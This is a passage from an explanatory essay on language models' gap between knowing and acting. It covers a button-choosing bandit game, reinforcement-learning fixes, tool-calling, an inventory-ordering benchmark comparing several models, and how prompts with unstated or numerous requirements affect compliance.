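Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized model from Google, to write down this method, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran 64 games of 50 presses each. In 87% of decisions, the model's calculations identified the right button. Even then, it mostly pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. It did so in 58% of cases and pressed the right button in 21%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89% for correct calculations and 64% for these greedy choices.)

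In Schmied and colleagues' sample response, after 11 presses on two buttons, the model gives blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47, and the untried buttons infinity, noting that it will explore those later. It then states that green has the highest score and chooses it. It adds that the untried buttons have high priority only in its closing explanation. Schmied and colleagues grade the calculated scores, so a response like this counts as knowing the answer. But the model makes its mistake in the written reasoning, when it compares the scores, and its action is consistent with that comparison. At least some of the measured gap between knowing and acting may therefore be ordinary faulty reasoning.

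They then trained the two smaller Gemma models by reinforcement learning, which strengthened the reasoning and choices that had led to higher rewards. Both models earned more, and the smallest tried more of the buttons. The smallest model's average result at noughts and crosses against a random opponent, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, rose from 0.15 to 0.75. A simpler change helped more in the button game. The 27B model came close to the standard method when every button was pressed once for it at the start of each game, since trying every button was the part of the advice it had neglected.

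They describe the training as narrowing the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap on the 27B model and trained the others. Their evidence is that the trained models played better, as they did not measure the gap again. *PaperGuide* (2026) gives a direct comparison on a version with three buttons. When its reasoning was correct, a model trained to read research papers chose the right button 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Choosing at random would give about 33%. Both models reasoned correctly in fewer than one step in six, so acting on correct reasoning was a smaller problem for them than reasoning correctly.

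Longer reasoning before an answer seems to help more, at least when the action is simple. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models call an external tool when a task requires one. One error was to judge correctly that a tool was necessary and then not call it. In the standard version of the large model Qwen3-235B, this error was 42.6 percentage points more common than the opposite error. In the version that reasons at length first, the difference was 2.0 points.

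The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the gap among the weaknesses of these systems, and notes that running the model's code in an external interpreter can get around it. This would work for the buttons, because a few lines of code would never skip an untried button. Using an interpreter also restores the arrangement in Mostow's work, where one process converts the advice and another carries it out. But it requires a rule exact enough to put into code.

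The models that managed the importer's stock had no such rule. Deb and Krishnan compared each model's costs with those of two programs. One reorders by a fixed formula and ignores all signs of trouble. The other sees the same signs as the model, calculates the probability of each hidden problem and simulates about 200 possible futures before it orders:

skill = (cost of fixed formula − cost of model) / (cost of fixed formula − cost of second program)

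In one run the fixed formula cost $9,101, the second program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives 562/2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means that the model would have done better to ignore the evidence. Each model played the same 50 scenarios once:

| Model | Hidden problems named | Scenarios cheaper than the fixed formula | Average skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 42 of 50 | 0.62 |
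| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 40 of 50 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 21 of 50 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 28 of 50 | −0.23 |

The models noticed problems almost equally well but differed greatly in how well they handled them. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested. It then had no stock for weeks but declined to order more because 104 units were already on their way, even though the same congestion was holding them up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted when a canal closed for two weeks. It paid for air freight, fixed its shipping rates for four weeks and ordered 80 units, although customers were buying about 20 a week and 117 units were already in transit.

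These models identified what was wrong but probably had not worked out what to do about it. "The port is congested" doesn't specify how much to order, just as "Ben is void in clubs" doesn't specify which card to play. Deb and Krishnan acknowledge that the second program also had the true probabilities of each kind of trouble, while the models had only a description in words. That may explain some of the difference in cost, but it cannot explain why two models did worse on average than a formula that had no information about the trouble.

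### What a new sentence changes

McCarthy wanted advisers to be able to leave out whatever was obvious. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how well this works with language models. One example is a travel assistant whose instructions cover its tone and task but don't mention visas. A human travel agent would remind a customer about visas anyway.

One study collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and the answers were tested against all of them using automatic checks that agreed with human judgement about 96% of the time. The models met 41% of the unstated requirements in at least 98% of answers. That share was highest for formatting requirements, at 71%, and lowest, at 23%, for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances,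 such as warning about the weather, which are also the ones an adviser is most likely to forget.

Models' default behaviour was also unstable. Success on an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as success on a stated one, and large drops after a model update were nearly twice as common. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt didn't ask for it. An adviser who relied on the old behaviour would have had no warning, because the prompt hadn't changed.

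Stating every requirement creates a different problem. The models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but compliance also fell for others that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples fell by 81%.

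McCarthy's remaining conditions are in doubt here. In the puzzle about Bob, an adviser can follow the rules to work out what "Bob is young" will change. In a prompt, a new sentence may weaken an unrelated one, even though nothing in their wording suggests it. Someone can therefore write advice without knowing how the model works inside, but cannot reliably predict its effects. Yang and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest was the best at guessing unstated requirements. Newer models may well cope with longer lists. Updates remain a problem even with better models, because each replacement can bring different defaults.

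As their own remedy, Yang and colleagues had a program try prompts for Llama 3.3 that stated different subsets of the 20 requirements, then keep the prompt that did best on all 20. Compliance rose by 3.8% on average, and the prompts became more than 40% shorter, because many of the sentences had asked for things the model did anyway. But somebody must first list the requirements and supply a check for each, so an adviser has to turn a requirement such as "be helpful to travellers" into something a machine can test.
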